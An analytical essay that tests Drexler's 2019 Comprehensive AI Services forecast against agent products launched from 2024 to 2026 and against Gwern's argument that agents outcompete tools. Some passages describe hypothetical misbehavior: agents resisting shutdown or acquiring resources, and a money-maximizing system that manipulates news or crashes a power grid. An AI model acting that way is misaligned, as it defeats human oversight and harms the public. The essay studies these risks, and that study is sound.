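# Autonomous agent products from 2024 to 2026 as a test of the Comprehensive AI Services forecast

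## AI services, AI agents and the products in question

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how advanced artificial intelligence could develop, published by the engineer Eric Drexler in 2019. In it, general intelligence is a property of a wide and growing set of AI services rather than of any single machine. Each service performs some task for somebody, and some develop new services. When Drexler published the model, most people encountered AI as web search, speech recognition or machine translation. Since 2024, AI companies have been selling quite different products, which they call agents. These accept a goal in ordinary language, work out the steps and carry them out with little supervision. Drexler had forecast that autonomous general agents would add no compelling value to a world with comprehensive services, so the products look like a test of the forecast. How good a test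 they are depends heavily on what "agent" means, because Drexler and the companies use the word for different things.

In his 2019 technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler objected that studies of superintelligence had modelled it as a single rational agent with goals, like an idealised human decision maker. Actual AI systems, he argued, come out of research and development and perform tasks. Research and development itself consists of tasks that AI can automate bit by bit, so AI technology could improve at an accelerating rate without any self-improving agent. His stock example of a service is translation. A translation system takes in a text, outputs it in another language, and stops. A better system would know a good deal of history, psychology and chemistry, and Drexler saw no reason why it should not know more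 than any human. But a developer who optimises it for quality and efficiency directs all of that knowledge at the text in hand.

An AI service, in this sense, performs a bounded task, meaning one with a set scope, a set budget and an end. Agents can meet this definition. When an audience member asked in 2018 at what point services become agents, Drexler answered that many already are. A self-driving car, for example, plans, decides and acts in order to take a passenger from one place to another. The 2019 report likewise includes the development of "stable, task-oriented AI agents" among the services. Drexler doubted the value of the AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, a single system with general abilities that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. He made separate claims about the timing, dangers and value of such agents, and some of these claims could prove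 right even if others prove wrong.

### Models, scaffolds and workflows

The products that companies now sell as agents are built on a foundation model, a large neural network that a developer trains on very broad data and uses for many purposes. In these products it is a large language model, which takes in a sequence of text fragments called tokens, and in some cases images, and produces more tokens. An assistant, such as the original ChatGPT, adds fairly little to the model. The model answers questions or drafts text, and the user takes any action.

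Engineers enable a text generator to take actions by surrounding it with a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to run in. OpenAI's engineers call it a harness. A tool is a function, such as a web search or a command on a computer, that the scaffold can run when the model's output calls for it. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2025) shows how much the scaffold can affect results. Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model on the 489 problems it could run from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. With a command line, a file editor and a planning tool, and one attempt per problem, the model solved 63.7% of them. It solved 70.3% inside software that made several attempts in parallel, discarded any that broke the project's visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest.

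Scaffolds also differ in what decides the next step. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang use this difference to separate workflows from agents in *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the order of the steps, and the model fills in each one. A program that calls a model to write marketing copy and then calls a model to translate it is a workflow. In an agent, the model directs the process and picks tools as it goes. An agent product is one in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, with little step-by-step direction. Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to use the simplest design that works, which for many applications is a single well-prepared call to a model, because agents cost more and their errors can compound.

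Orchestration means that one model or program directs others. A programmer can write the directing program by hand, or a central model can split up a job, give the pieces to worker models and combine the results. Schluntz and Zhang classify the central-model version as a workflow, presumably because code fixes the pattern of splitting and combining in advance. But the central model decides what the pieces are, so the distinction between workflow and agent is blurry here.

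Many people use "agent" more loosely than this. At a product launch in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defined agents as AI systems that "can do work for you independently", which would also cover many workflows. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the remark in his blog post *Introducing Operator* (2025), where he called the term notoriously vague. His main complaint, in a separate note on *Building effective agents*, is that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition.

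### One coding request, step by step

OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI, the version of its coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, traces a request through it. The user types one sentence asking Codex to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will receive. The prompt begins with general instructions and a description of each tool: a shell tool that runs commands on the computer, a tool for updating a plan, web search, and anything else the user has connected. Next is a message about permissions, which lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when it must ask before running a command. The prompt then includes any standing instructions from the user, names the current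 folder, and ends with the user's sentence.

From this the model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example it produces a little reasoning about the diagram and then a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model can then request another command, perhaps to look at the source code or to write the diagram into the file. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, in this case to report that the diagram is done. The scaffold then stops and returns control to the user. If the user replies that something is missing from the diagram, the scaffold adds the reply to the end of the same prompt and the loop starts again.

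Codex is an agent rather than a workflow because no programmer decided that it should start with the README or how many commands the job would need. Bolin mentions that a single turn could involve hundreds of tool calls.

Because the prompt contains everything that has happened so far, it gets longer at every step. If each step adds about *k* tokens, step *n* sends about *nk* tokens, and a job of *N* steps sends roughly *kN*²/2 in total. Codex avoids most of the computation by starting each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one. OpenAI's servers can then reuse their earlier work and process only the newest part, so the computation grows in proportion to *N* instead of *N*². Even with caching, the prompt can still outgrow the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle in one call, input and output together. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex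 replaces the history with a shorter substitute and continues.

The loop changes files and prompts but not the model's parameters, so in this respect Codex is unlike the self-modifying agent in Drexler's report. The controls on Codex also lie outside the model. Schluntz and Zhang mention stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of iterations, as a common way to keep control. Codex runs its built-in shell tool in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. The sandbox doesn't cover tools that the user connects from elsewhere, which have to enforce their own limits.

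### Coding agents, computer-use agents and long-running assistants

Coding agents work on a software project in the way the README example shows. Schluntz and Zhang explain that coding suits agents because automated tests can show whether code does what it should, and a model can use a failed test as feedback for its next attempt. People still need to review whether a change fits the wider system. Some coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, run in the developer's own terminal. Others run on a separate computer. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented an agent with its own shell, code editor and browser inside a sandbox. The cloud version of Codex, announced in *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025), sets up a separate container for every task and loads the customer's code into it, so a programmer can assign several tasks at once and read the results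 later. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* introduced much the same arrangement for Claude Code.

A computer-use agent runs a similar loop through a screen. Screenshots take the place of command output, and the model's tool calls are clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. The agent uses the same buttons, menus and text fields that people do, so nobody has to build a special connection to each program, as OpenAI explained in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) gives the example of a form that needs data from the user's computer and the web. Claude checks a spreadsheet, opens a browser, finds the right pages and fills in the fields.

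An agent that can click on anything can also buy things and send messages, so developers made such agents defer to the user at certain points. Operator, OpenAI's first consumer product of this kind, asks the user to take over to enter passwords and payment details. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it should also seek approval before it submits an order or sends an email, and OpenAI trained it to decline banking transactions.

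Long-running assistants keep memory from one job to the next and can start work at a set time without a new request. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a modest version, in which users can set a completed task to recur, such as a report on business metrics every Monday morning. OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, goes much further. It runs on the user's own computer, takes messages through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, keeps its memory in files, and wakes at regular intervals to check whether anything needs doing.

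Some products belong to more than one of these kinds. Claude Code is a coding agent, but Anthropic's documentation also explains how to let it open apps and click around on a Mac. Deep research tools fit none of the kinds neatly. OpenAI's version, launched with *Introducing deep research* (2025), searches the web by itself, changes course based on what it finds and returns a report with citations. It runs the full agent loop, but from the outside it resembles Drexler's translator because it takes a question, returns a text and then stops.

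### Launches from 2024 to 2026

The table gives the main launches up to the end of 2025, with what each product could do unattended by its developer's account.

| Launch | Product | Who announced it | What it could do unattended at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2024 | Devin | Wu, for Cognition | Go from a link to a reported software problem to a tested fix |
| 22 October 2024 | Claude computer use | Anthropic | Operate a desktop through dozens of steps, sometimes hundreds, in customers' early trials |
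| 23 January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI | Run web errands up to the login, the payment or the final order |
| 2 February 2025 | Deep research | OpenAI | Search and read for 5 to 30 minutes, then write a report |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code | Anthropic | Finish in one pass some coding tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more |
| 16 May 2025 | Codex (cloud version) | OpenAI | Work 1 to 30 minutes on each of many parallel coding tasks, without internet access |
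| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Combine browsing, code and connected apps in one job, and repeat jobs on a schedule |
| 20 October 2025 | Claude Code on the web | Anthropic | Run several coding sessions at once on Anthropic's servers |
| November 2025 | OpenClaw, at first under the name Clawdbot | Peter Steinberger | Stay running on the user's machine and act on a timer |

The durations aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's 45 minutes is the time a person would have needed, while OpenAI's 1 to 30 minutes is the time Codex took. Few people could try the earliest products. Cognition had a waitlist for Devin, and OpenAI at first offered Operator only to American subscribers on a $200-a-month plan, as Willison noted.

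Early success rates were low, though well above previous results. In Cognition's test on a random quarter of SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes, Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems. The best earlier results were 1.96% without help and 4.80% for models told which files to edit. Anthropic called computer use "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and warned that Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, Claude scored 14.9% from screenshots alone, against 7.8% for the next-best system, and 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps.

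Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out that every task in OpenAI's demonstrations, such as buying concert tickets or ordering groceries, was already easy without an agent. This is a fair criticism of the demonstrations, but people might want an agent for other tasks. OpenAI provided a little evidence on this six months later, when it wrote that many of the requests users had brought to Operator were better suited to deep research, a tool that reads and writes but cannot operate websites. It merged the two into ChatGPT agent and closed Operator's separate site. On SpreadsheetBench, which tests the editing of realistic spreadsheets, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent scored 45.5%, compared with 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel and 71.3% for humans.

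Developers expected users to supervise their agents closely. Anthropic promised that Claude Code would keep the user "in the loop at every step", and OpenAI told Codex customers that they still had to review all of the agent's code by hand before using it. Some restrictions were soon loosened. Codex had no internet access during tasks when it launched in May 2025, but by 3 June OpenAI was letting users switch it on.

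Many later releases let agents work longer between human checks. In September 2025, alongside its Sonnet 4.5 model, Anthropic gave Claude Code checkpoints, which let a user return the code to an earlier state, and background tasks, which keep running while the agent does something else. Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* recommended these for handing over broad jobs, such as extensive restructuring of existing code. Anthropic has since made orchestration a feature that customers can switch on. Its documentation covers teams of Claude Code sessions that share a task list and message one another. IT Brief New Zealand reported on "dynamic workflows", in which Claude draws up a plan from the user's request, divides the job among parallel agents and assigns other agents to check or challenge the findings before it combines them. Anthropic designed these workflows for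 jobs that last hours or days, and they save progress so that an interrupted job can resume. They are not workflows in Schluntz and Zhang's strict sense, because the model, not a programmer, draws up the plan.

Since February 2026, users have been able to watch a deep research run as it happens, interrupt it and point it to new sources. They can also connect it to other apps or restrict it to websites they trust. Anthropic's cloud coding sessions began as a research preview in October 2025. On 23 September 2026, the company announced that they were generally available to Pro, Max and Team subscribers and to business customers with certain licences.

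## Turning the 2019 report into checkable predictions

*Reframing Superintelligence* grew out of a series of Google Docs that Drexler shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. He did not write it as a list of forecasts, and he apologised in the preface for making only a modest effort to harmonise the terminology. The same idea therefore appears in several sections with different degrees of confidence, so critics and defenders can each find a sentence that supports their view. A fair test has to identify the claims Drexler committed himself to, then decide which observations would count against each one before looking at the evidence.

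### Forecasts and recommendations

In section 4, Drexler explains that the AI-services model is both descriptive and prescriptive. It describes how developers already worked. Research and development produced applications that translated languages, steered cars, recognised faces and beat Go masters, and he expected the pattern to extend to services of superhuman quality. The model also prescribes that developers deliberately keep to this pattern, because it avoids the classic risks of self-modifying agents. He thought it fortunate that the two agree, since people adopt a safety strategy more readily when it fits what they already do. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he described the model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

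The difference between a forecast and a recommendation matters because a forecast is wrong if events turn out otherwise, but a recommendation isn't wrong just because people ignore it. If a doctor advises a patient to stop smoking and the patient carries on, the advice is no worse, but a prediction that the patient would stop would have been wrong. Likewise, if companies build open-ended, self-modifying agents, any forecast that they wouldn't is wrong, but advice against building them could still be right.

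A recommendation usually rests on facts that people can check, so it can turn out to be a poor one. Drexler recommends services partly because he thinks developers give up nothing by choosing them. He describes AGI agents as harder to build, riskier and no more valuable in use. If companies that kept to bounded services fell steadily behind companies that didn't, his advice might still make sense as a safety measure, but following it would put developers at a disadvantage.

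In some sentences he both predicts and recommends. In section 11, for example, he writes that "we can expect and encourage developers to note and avoid" designs that produce unexpected behaviour. A test should include only the prediction, because the recommendation would not be refuted if developers ignored such behaviour.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, puts Drexler's recent essays in neither category. He reads them as an attempt to make people aware of the range of systems they could build, so that they can choose better. He may be right about the essays, and parts of the 2019 report also read this way, but section 12 is about incentives, which have consequences we can look for.

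### The argument of section 12

Drexler starts from two reasons people had given for thinking that AGI agents are more or less inevitable. Self-improving AI might produce them almost unavoidably, or they might be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. He answers the first argument with his account of automated research, which does not depend on a self-improving agent. The rest of the section is about the second.

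Drexler starts from the idea that people want AI to do things such as drive a car, prove a theorem or care for a patient. They care about the scope, quality and reliability of the service, and how much time, money and human effort it takes. He grants that scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions will lead some people to build self-directed, human-like agents. But he thinks military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare are stronger drives, and he argues that these do not in themselves require such agents.

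Drexler next observes that no single service needs every ability; a driving system, for example, does not have to prove theorems. But meeting a demand for new services of every kind requires a general ability to develop new abilities when somebody wants them. He breaks this down into ordinary engineering work: finding out what the user needs, designing and building a system, testing it, deploying it, collecting feedback and upgrading it. AI systems can provide each of these as a service.

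An AGI agent would need all the same functions, but according to Drexler it would contain them in a single opaque system, whereas the services model keeps them as separate, visible components. He thinks the separate arrangement is better because developers can test a component by itself, go back to an earlier version, or have independent systems check each other's work. It also grows out of existing engineering practice, while he expected an AGI agent to need conceptual breakthroughs, both to build it and to use it safely. He concludes that there is no compelling practical reason to take on the harder and riskier project.

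This is an argument about a margin. If *S* stands for comprehensive services, *A* for AGI agents and *V* for the practical value people get from whatever they have, the value claim is that

*V*(*S* + *A*) − *V*(*S*)

is small, too small to make up for the added difficulty and risk. An AGI agent might be worth an enormous amount to a world that had nothing else. Drexler's point is that it would arrive in a world that already had *S*, and he uses the phrase "marginal instrumental value" for what it would add.

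The step from "the same functions" to "about the same value" is the most open to doubt. One system that does a whole job might do it better than several that pass pieces of it to one another, or might save people the effort of dividing it up. That saving would count, since Drexler includes human effort in his list of what matters. He asserts in section 13 that services give up neither efficiency nor generality, but he argues for this mostly from the nature of the tasks and from engineering practice, which can change.

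### Which agents he meant

The opening summary sentence of section 12 is about "self-modifying AGI agents". An earlier passage, II.2.2, describes them more fully as potentially unstable agents that undergo autonomous, open-ended self-transformation.

Drexler includes agents among the services in several passages. Section 12 itself mentions "stable agent services". In II.2.2 he expects comprehensive services to include adaptive, upgradable agents that work on tasks, and in II.5.7 he expects people to want AI systems that plan and act in the world. He goes furthest in Section 13, where he says that agent services that are "artificial, intelligent, and general" are surely useful and places them within the scope of the model.

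Real products may have only some features of the AGI agent. For example, a personal assistant could run for years on an unchanging model, and a coding agent could rewrite part of its own scaffold as a job with a fixed end. Drexler acknowledged that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and suggested thinking of AGI as a possible branch off the services path. This view is sensible as engineering, but it makes scoring harder, because a product with only some of the features can count for or against his forecast depending on who classifies it.

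Drexler thought it likely that somebody would build AGI agents "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to realise the dream of AGI and comprehensive services would make it easier. If a laboratory announced a self-modifying, open-ended agent, that would be what section 12 leads us to expect. The announcement would bear on the value claim only if the agent turned out to be worth much more than the alternatives.

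Drexler seems to concede the appeal of one sort of agent. In section 14 he mentions the possibility, or likelihood, that people will build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as maximising money. In section 18 he imagines giving a system internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in a share price, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to cause it. The system's owner might well find it valuable, at least until law enforcement intervened. In section 19 Drexler writes that it is hard to find human goals that anything else would serve better than bounded systems, but he limits this remark to bounded goals and excludes those that are "explicitly world-optimizing". Getting as much money as possible is not a bounded goal, so the value claim is weaker for people who want as much as possible of something than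 for people who want particular things done.

### A strong reading and a weak one

"AGI agents offer no compelling value" has two possible readings. The strong reading is that agents will not be worth building. One popular coding agent would refute this, and the launches since 2024 appear to prove Drexler wrong. The weak reading is that open-ended autonomy adds little to what task-focused agents and other services already provide.

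The text supports the weak reading. The strong reading requires dropping "AGI" from the title of section 12 and ignoring every passage in which Drexler counts stable agents among the services. Even on the weak reading, his wording varies in strength. In II.2.2 it is "difficult to see" how self-transforming agents would provide any additional value. In II.1 they would offer no "unique and substantial value", and in II.5.1 the incentives to build them look "remarkably small". In section 28 the advantages are only "questionable". These differences may come from the report's origin as separate documents, and it would be unfair to hold him to the most extreme phrase. "No compelling value" leaves room for some value. The fairest claim to test is that the extra value would be too small to justify the extra difficulty and risk.

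The weak reading still implies a prediction. Many of the people Drexler was answering thought self-improving agents would be so valuable that anyone who could build one would be under great pressure to do it. He argued that they would be optional. If he was right, companies that keep their systems task-focused should be able to match the ones that don't.

### Whether the value claim could fail

A sceptic might object that the value claim cannot be proved wrong. If somebody builds an open-ended agent that people love, Drexler's defender can reply that it serves its users, so it is a service, and comprehensive services include it by definition. Section 13 gives this objection some support. Drexler writes there that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and that anyone who proposes that an AGI agent could provide services beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood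 the model or rejected it. He adds that fully developed services would include a seamless interface to all the others, which would act much as people imagine a well-behaved AGI agent would.

The value claim can be tested even if every useful agent counts as a service, because Drexler's definition settles only which jobs services cover. It leaves open their quality, reliability, speed and price, which section 12 lists among the things people care about. A self-modifying, open-ended system could do exactly the same jobs far better or more cheaply, and the value claim would then be false.

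This test requires classifying each product by how it is built and what job it has before considering whether people find it useful. The criteria are whether it changes its own model or goals while in use, and whether its job has an end, a budget and a set scope. A system that changes itself and has an open-ended job counts as an AGI agent, however useful it is. A system that stops when its task is done counts as a service, even if the product fails. Classifying products after the sales figures came in would let either side sort them to support its own view every time.

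Drexler writes that someone may reject the model on grounds of feasibility or coherence, which gives the claim a second way to fail. Comprehensive services might be impossible, or far too expensive, without an AGI agent to coordinate them. People would then need the agent to get the services at all, so it would add more than the small margin of value that the claim assumes.

### What would count for and against each claim

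Testing the value claim requires comparing open-ended systems with good task-focused agents on the same work. The claim gains support if people who have both get little extra from the open-ended kind, or if they buy systems sold as general and autonomous and then use them for a series of limited jobs. It loses support if systems that set their own direction or modify themselves do valuable work that task-focused agents, directed by people, cannot match at a similar cost. Sales of a coding agent that fixes a bug and stops are useful evidence only if buyers could also have chosen an open-ended system, since Drexler expected people to want task-focused agents. Comparing an agent with a chatbot doesn't test the claim either, because both belong to *S*.

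*S* is supposed to be comprehensive and today's services are not, so an open-ended agent might do better now on some job only because nobody has built a service for it yet. A defender could fairly explain a gap this way if it closed within a year or so. The explanation would become less convincing if the gap persisted while developers worked hard to close it.

The precedence claim is in section 29, where Drexler writes that broad, superintelligent-level services "will (or readily could)" come before agents of that level. He reasons that the technology for rapid AI improvement will probably emerge from many different research tools, and that whoever could use it to build an AGI agent could also use it to build services. Nobody can check the literal claim until superintelligent systems exist, but one can check a smaller version of it at each level of ability along the way. The claim is supported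 if bounded systems reach a given standard in, say, programming or research before open-ended agents do, and weakened if the open-ended agent comes first and developers then derive narrower services from it.

The wording leaves the length of the gap unclear, but Drexler wanted services to come first so that people could use them for advice and security against dangerous agents. A lead of three weeks, about the time an engineer might need to put a loop around a new model, would fit the wording but be too short for that purpose. A lead should count only if it is long enough for people to build some defences with the services.

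The composition claim appears in sections 15, 38 and 39, and Drexler states it most plainly in the title of 17.5, "Broad capabilities are best built by composing well-focused competencies". He argues that human organisations achieve more than individuals by dividing up knowledge, that people learn organic chemistry and financial management separately because the two have little to do with each other, and that AI systems in 2019 were narrow. He thought it would be surprising if any single network design were best at proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. In section 39 he pictures all possible tasks as a space, with similar tasks close together and each service covering a patch of it like a tile. A system could represent tasks and services as lists of numbers and send each task to the nearest service. If no service covers a task, a service that develops services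 would make a new one.

If Drexler is right, the best broad systems should consist of separately developed specialists, and adding a specialist should improve the result. If one model, trained on a very wide mixture of data, equals or beats the specialists in most of their own fields, he is wrong about the best way to build broad ability. It is hard to say, though, what counts as a component. In section 38 he cites a translation network from Google researchers in which one part learned to send sentence fragments to a few "experts", chosen from thousands of small subnetworks. The experts became specialised during training, without anyone assigning them subjects. If specialisation inside one network counts as composition, almost any large network will pass the test. A better criterion is whether developers can build, test and replace the parts separately, because Drexler attributes the safety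 benefit to that separation. A team of copies of one model, each with different instructions, would partly meet this criterion. The roles are distinct and somebody can inspect the messages between them, but all the ability comes from the same model.

The main passages on the separation claim are I.6 and 28.6. Drexler held that systems for developing AI would remain distinct from the products they make, writing that "stable systems build stable systems". An online translator does not need the machinery that trains translators, and a product that stays the same can be tested extensively before release. Separation also allows products to pool their experience. If *N* self-driving cars send their data to one development centre, the centre gathers a given amount of experience in roughly 1/*N* of the time and the training cost per car falls by the same factor, so a car that learned only from its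 own driving could not compete.

This claim has two parts. The first is that products do not change themselves in use. It holds if developers make improvements centrally and release fixed versions, and fails if deployed products retrain themselves with no separate round of testing. The second, stated in section 28.6, is that agents are "products, not development tools". It fails if AI companies hand much of their own research to general-purpose agents, especially the same agents they sell. A company could easily do this and still release each new model as a fixed, tested version, so the first part could hold while the second fails.

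Drexler makes the bounded-goals claim in section 19, in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same subgoals, such as self-preservation and resources. Drexler accepts this for goals that extend indefinitely into the future, but not for tasks of limited scope and duration, where pursuing such subgoals would waste effort. The claim would gain support if agents on bounded tasks left alone any access, money or influence the task did not need, and did so more consistently as developers trained them harder for efficiency. Evidence against it would be agents that resist being shut down or acquire resources during a task with a clear end, particularly if better training made this more common.

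A task with a narrow subject is not necessarily bounded. Drexler repeats a remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. So a fair test needs a task with a limited budget and a point at which the work is good enough. Drexler argues that convergent subgoals have no value for a bounded task. An agent might still pursue them because of a fault in its training. That would not prove his argument about their value wrong, but it would make the argument less reassuring.

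In section 27, Drexler makes the human-authority claim, that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He accepts that they will hand over tactical decisions such as missile guidance and high-frequency trading, which are too fast for humans, because a side that refused to automate them might lose. Strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, and he argues that an AI able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options to people. He also notes that a strategy people develop over years can include very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

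It would count against this prediction if companies or armed forces let AI set their goals, budgets or long-term plans, gained an advantage by doing so, and so put pressure on rivals to do the same. It would count in its favour if people kept making those choices even in organisations that automate nearly everything else. Coding agents that work for hours without asking permission are not evidence against it, as long as a person chose the project. Formal authority is a weak measure, though. Drexler allows for a decision maker under time pressure who scans a menu of options and makes "a quick, gut choice", and a manager who approves every proposal in two seconds would fit that description. A more informative measure would be how often people reject or change what the AI proposes, and whether they can do so without falling behind rivals.

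Section 35 contains the early-warning claim. Drexler writes that large failures rarely come before smaller ones. For example, small aircraft crashed before large ones did, and image classifiers failed on handwritten digits before vision systems failed in self-driving cars. He also predicts that developers will watch for unexpected failures and that safety researchers will advise them, or at least the responsible ones. A serious accident with agents would fit the claim if similar minor accidents had come first and developers had recorded and investigated them. It would contradict the claim if no similar minor accidents had come first, or if developers had ignored them.

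The prediction about attention is easy to satisfy as Drexler words it. He writes that developers will study, avoid or tolerate peculiar failures, but won't ignore them. A company that notices a fault, records it and ships the product anyway has tolerated the fault, so the prediction technically holds. The warning is useful only if it leads to some change, so it seems reasonable to look for one.

### Hedges, dates and probabilities

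The phrase "will (or readily could)", or a close variant, appears in at least five sections of the report, sometimes about the order in which systems arrive and sometimes about how developers will build them. This is a weak commitment, because a claim that something will or could happen is true even if it only could. If open-ended agents came before services of the same level, Drexler could reply that services could readily have come first.

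Still, "readily" implies that developers could have taken the services route without much extra time or money. Evidence against that would be developers who tried to build a set of specialised services, found it slow or expensive, and reached the same result sooner with a general agent. If nobody tried, the claim has not been refuted, but it should get no credit for that because it has not been tested.

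Drexler attaches no date to any of the seven claims, so a defender can always reply that a claim has not come true yet. He also uses the word "asymptotically" for both comprehensive services and automated research, which suggests gradual progress toward a limit with no particular moment of arrival. The best substitute for a date is a trend at comparable levels of ability. If the advantage of open-ended agents over task-focused ones grew with each generation of models, that would be evidence against the value claim, while a shrinking advantage would support it.

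Drexler gives no probabilities either, which rules out the usual way of scoring forecasts. The Brier score, for instance, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who said 60% is penalized much less for being wrong than one who said 99%. In his prediction about senior decision makers, Drexler writes "will likely", which could mean either. Without a value for *p*, we can judge whether the evidence points towards a claim or away from it, and how strongly, but not whether Drexler was overconfident.

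## The opposing prediction that agents would outcompete tools

Before Drexler's report came out, the essayist Gwern Branwen made nearly the opposite forecast in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay predicted that AI systems that act on their own would beat systems that only advise people, because the autonomous systems would be worth more to their users and also become more intelligent. In 2019, several readers of Drexler's report raised similar arguments against it.

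Gwern took the term "tool AI" from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like Google Maps by default. Programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and he thought a system that stopped after the calculation would be extraordinarily useful and far safer.

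Tools in this sense are a narrower class than Drexler's services. A self-driving car, for example, is an agent by Karnofsky's definition but a service by Drexler's. Gwern's reading list describes the 2019 report as an argument that narrow tool AI will win economically, but this description leaves out Drexler's stable agents. So evidence that agents beat tools is not enough to refute Drexler.

### Acting without waiting for a person

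Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, and a machine for the rest. If the machine becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* gets, this can't exceed 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a person who causes half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions prevents it from ever running more than twice as fast.

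The person also becomes more of a bottleneck as the machine improves. If a machine works for 54 minutes and a person then checks the result for 6, checking takes a tenth of the total time. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the job takes 11.4 minutes and checking takes more than half of it. Gwern argues that an owner may then do better to replace the person, even with an AI that is worse in many other respects.

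People can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By Gwern's account, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games from about 2007, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Gwern expects supervisors in other fields to become less useful too, because people who stop doing a job lose the skill to check it.

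Gwern adds that users want a task done rather than advice on how to do it. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving. He grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give much the same commercial explanation in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

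Drexler also expected people to leave high-frequency trading to machines, but not strategic decisions, and Amdahl's law partly supports this. If a person approves every command a coding agent runs, the human share of the total time, *h*, is large, and dropping the approvals saves a lot of time. If a person spends one hour choosing a project that takes the agent 99 hours, *h* is 1/100, so the work can still become up to a hundred times faster with that person in charge. The case for dropping step-by-step approval is therefore much stronger than the case for letting agents choose their own projects. The difference would shrink if agents could finish such projects in minutes, because the hour of choosing would then take up most of the time.

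### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern puts more weight on the argument about intelligence. Learning and reasoning involve many choices, such as which data to study and how long to work on a problem. A system that makes these choices well gets better results from the same resources.

A simple case is finding a cut-off point on a line between 0 and 1, where every point below the cut-off is labelled "no" and every point above it "yes". A system that receives labelled points at random needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the cut-off to within ε. A system that chooses its points can get the label of the middle point, discard the half that cannot contain the cut-off, and repeat, which takes about log₂(1/ε) labels. For an accuracy of 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 labels compared with 10. Gwern cites a result of this form for a toy problem, and the savings on realistic problems are usually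 smaller.

Choices of this kind occur throughout machine learning. A neural network can focus on the most relevant parts of an input, compute for longer on a hard one, or look something up in an external memory. One algorithm can select the next training examples, and another can search for better network designs. A system can also run experiments in the world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, began by learning to predict moves from human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in those games. Gwern also points out that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that learns only from their games may respond badly to moves no expert would make.

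Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting and just give advice. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time for its exploration to pay off. He also admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. By the same reasoning, the best open-ended agent is at least as good as the best bounded one, since it could always choose to stop. But the proof allows for a tie, so it doesn't establish the size of the difference, which is what the value claim is about.

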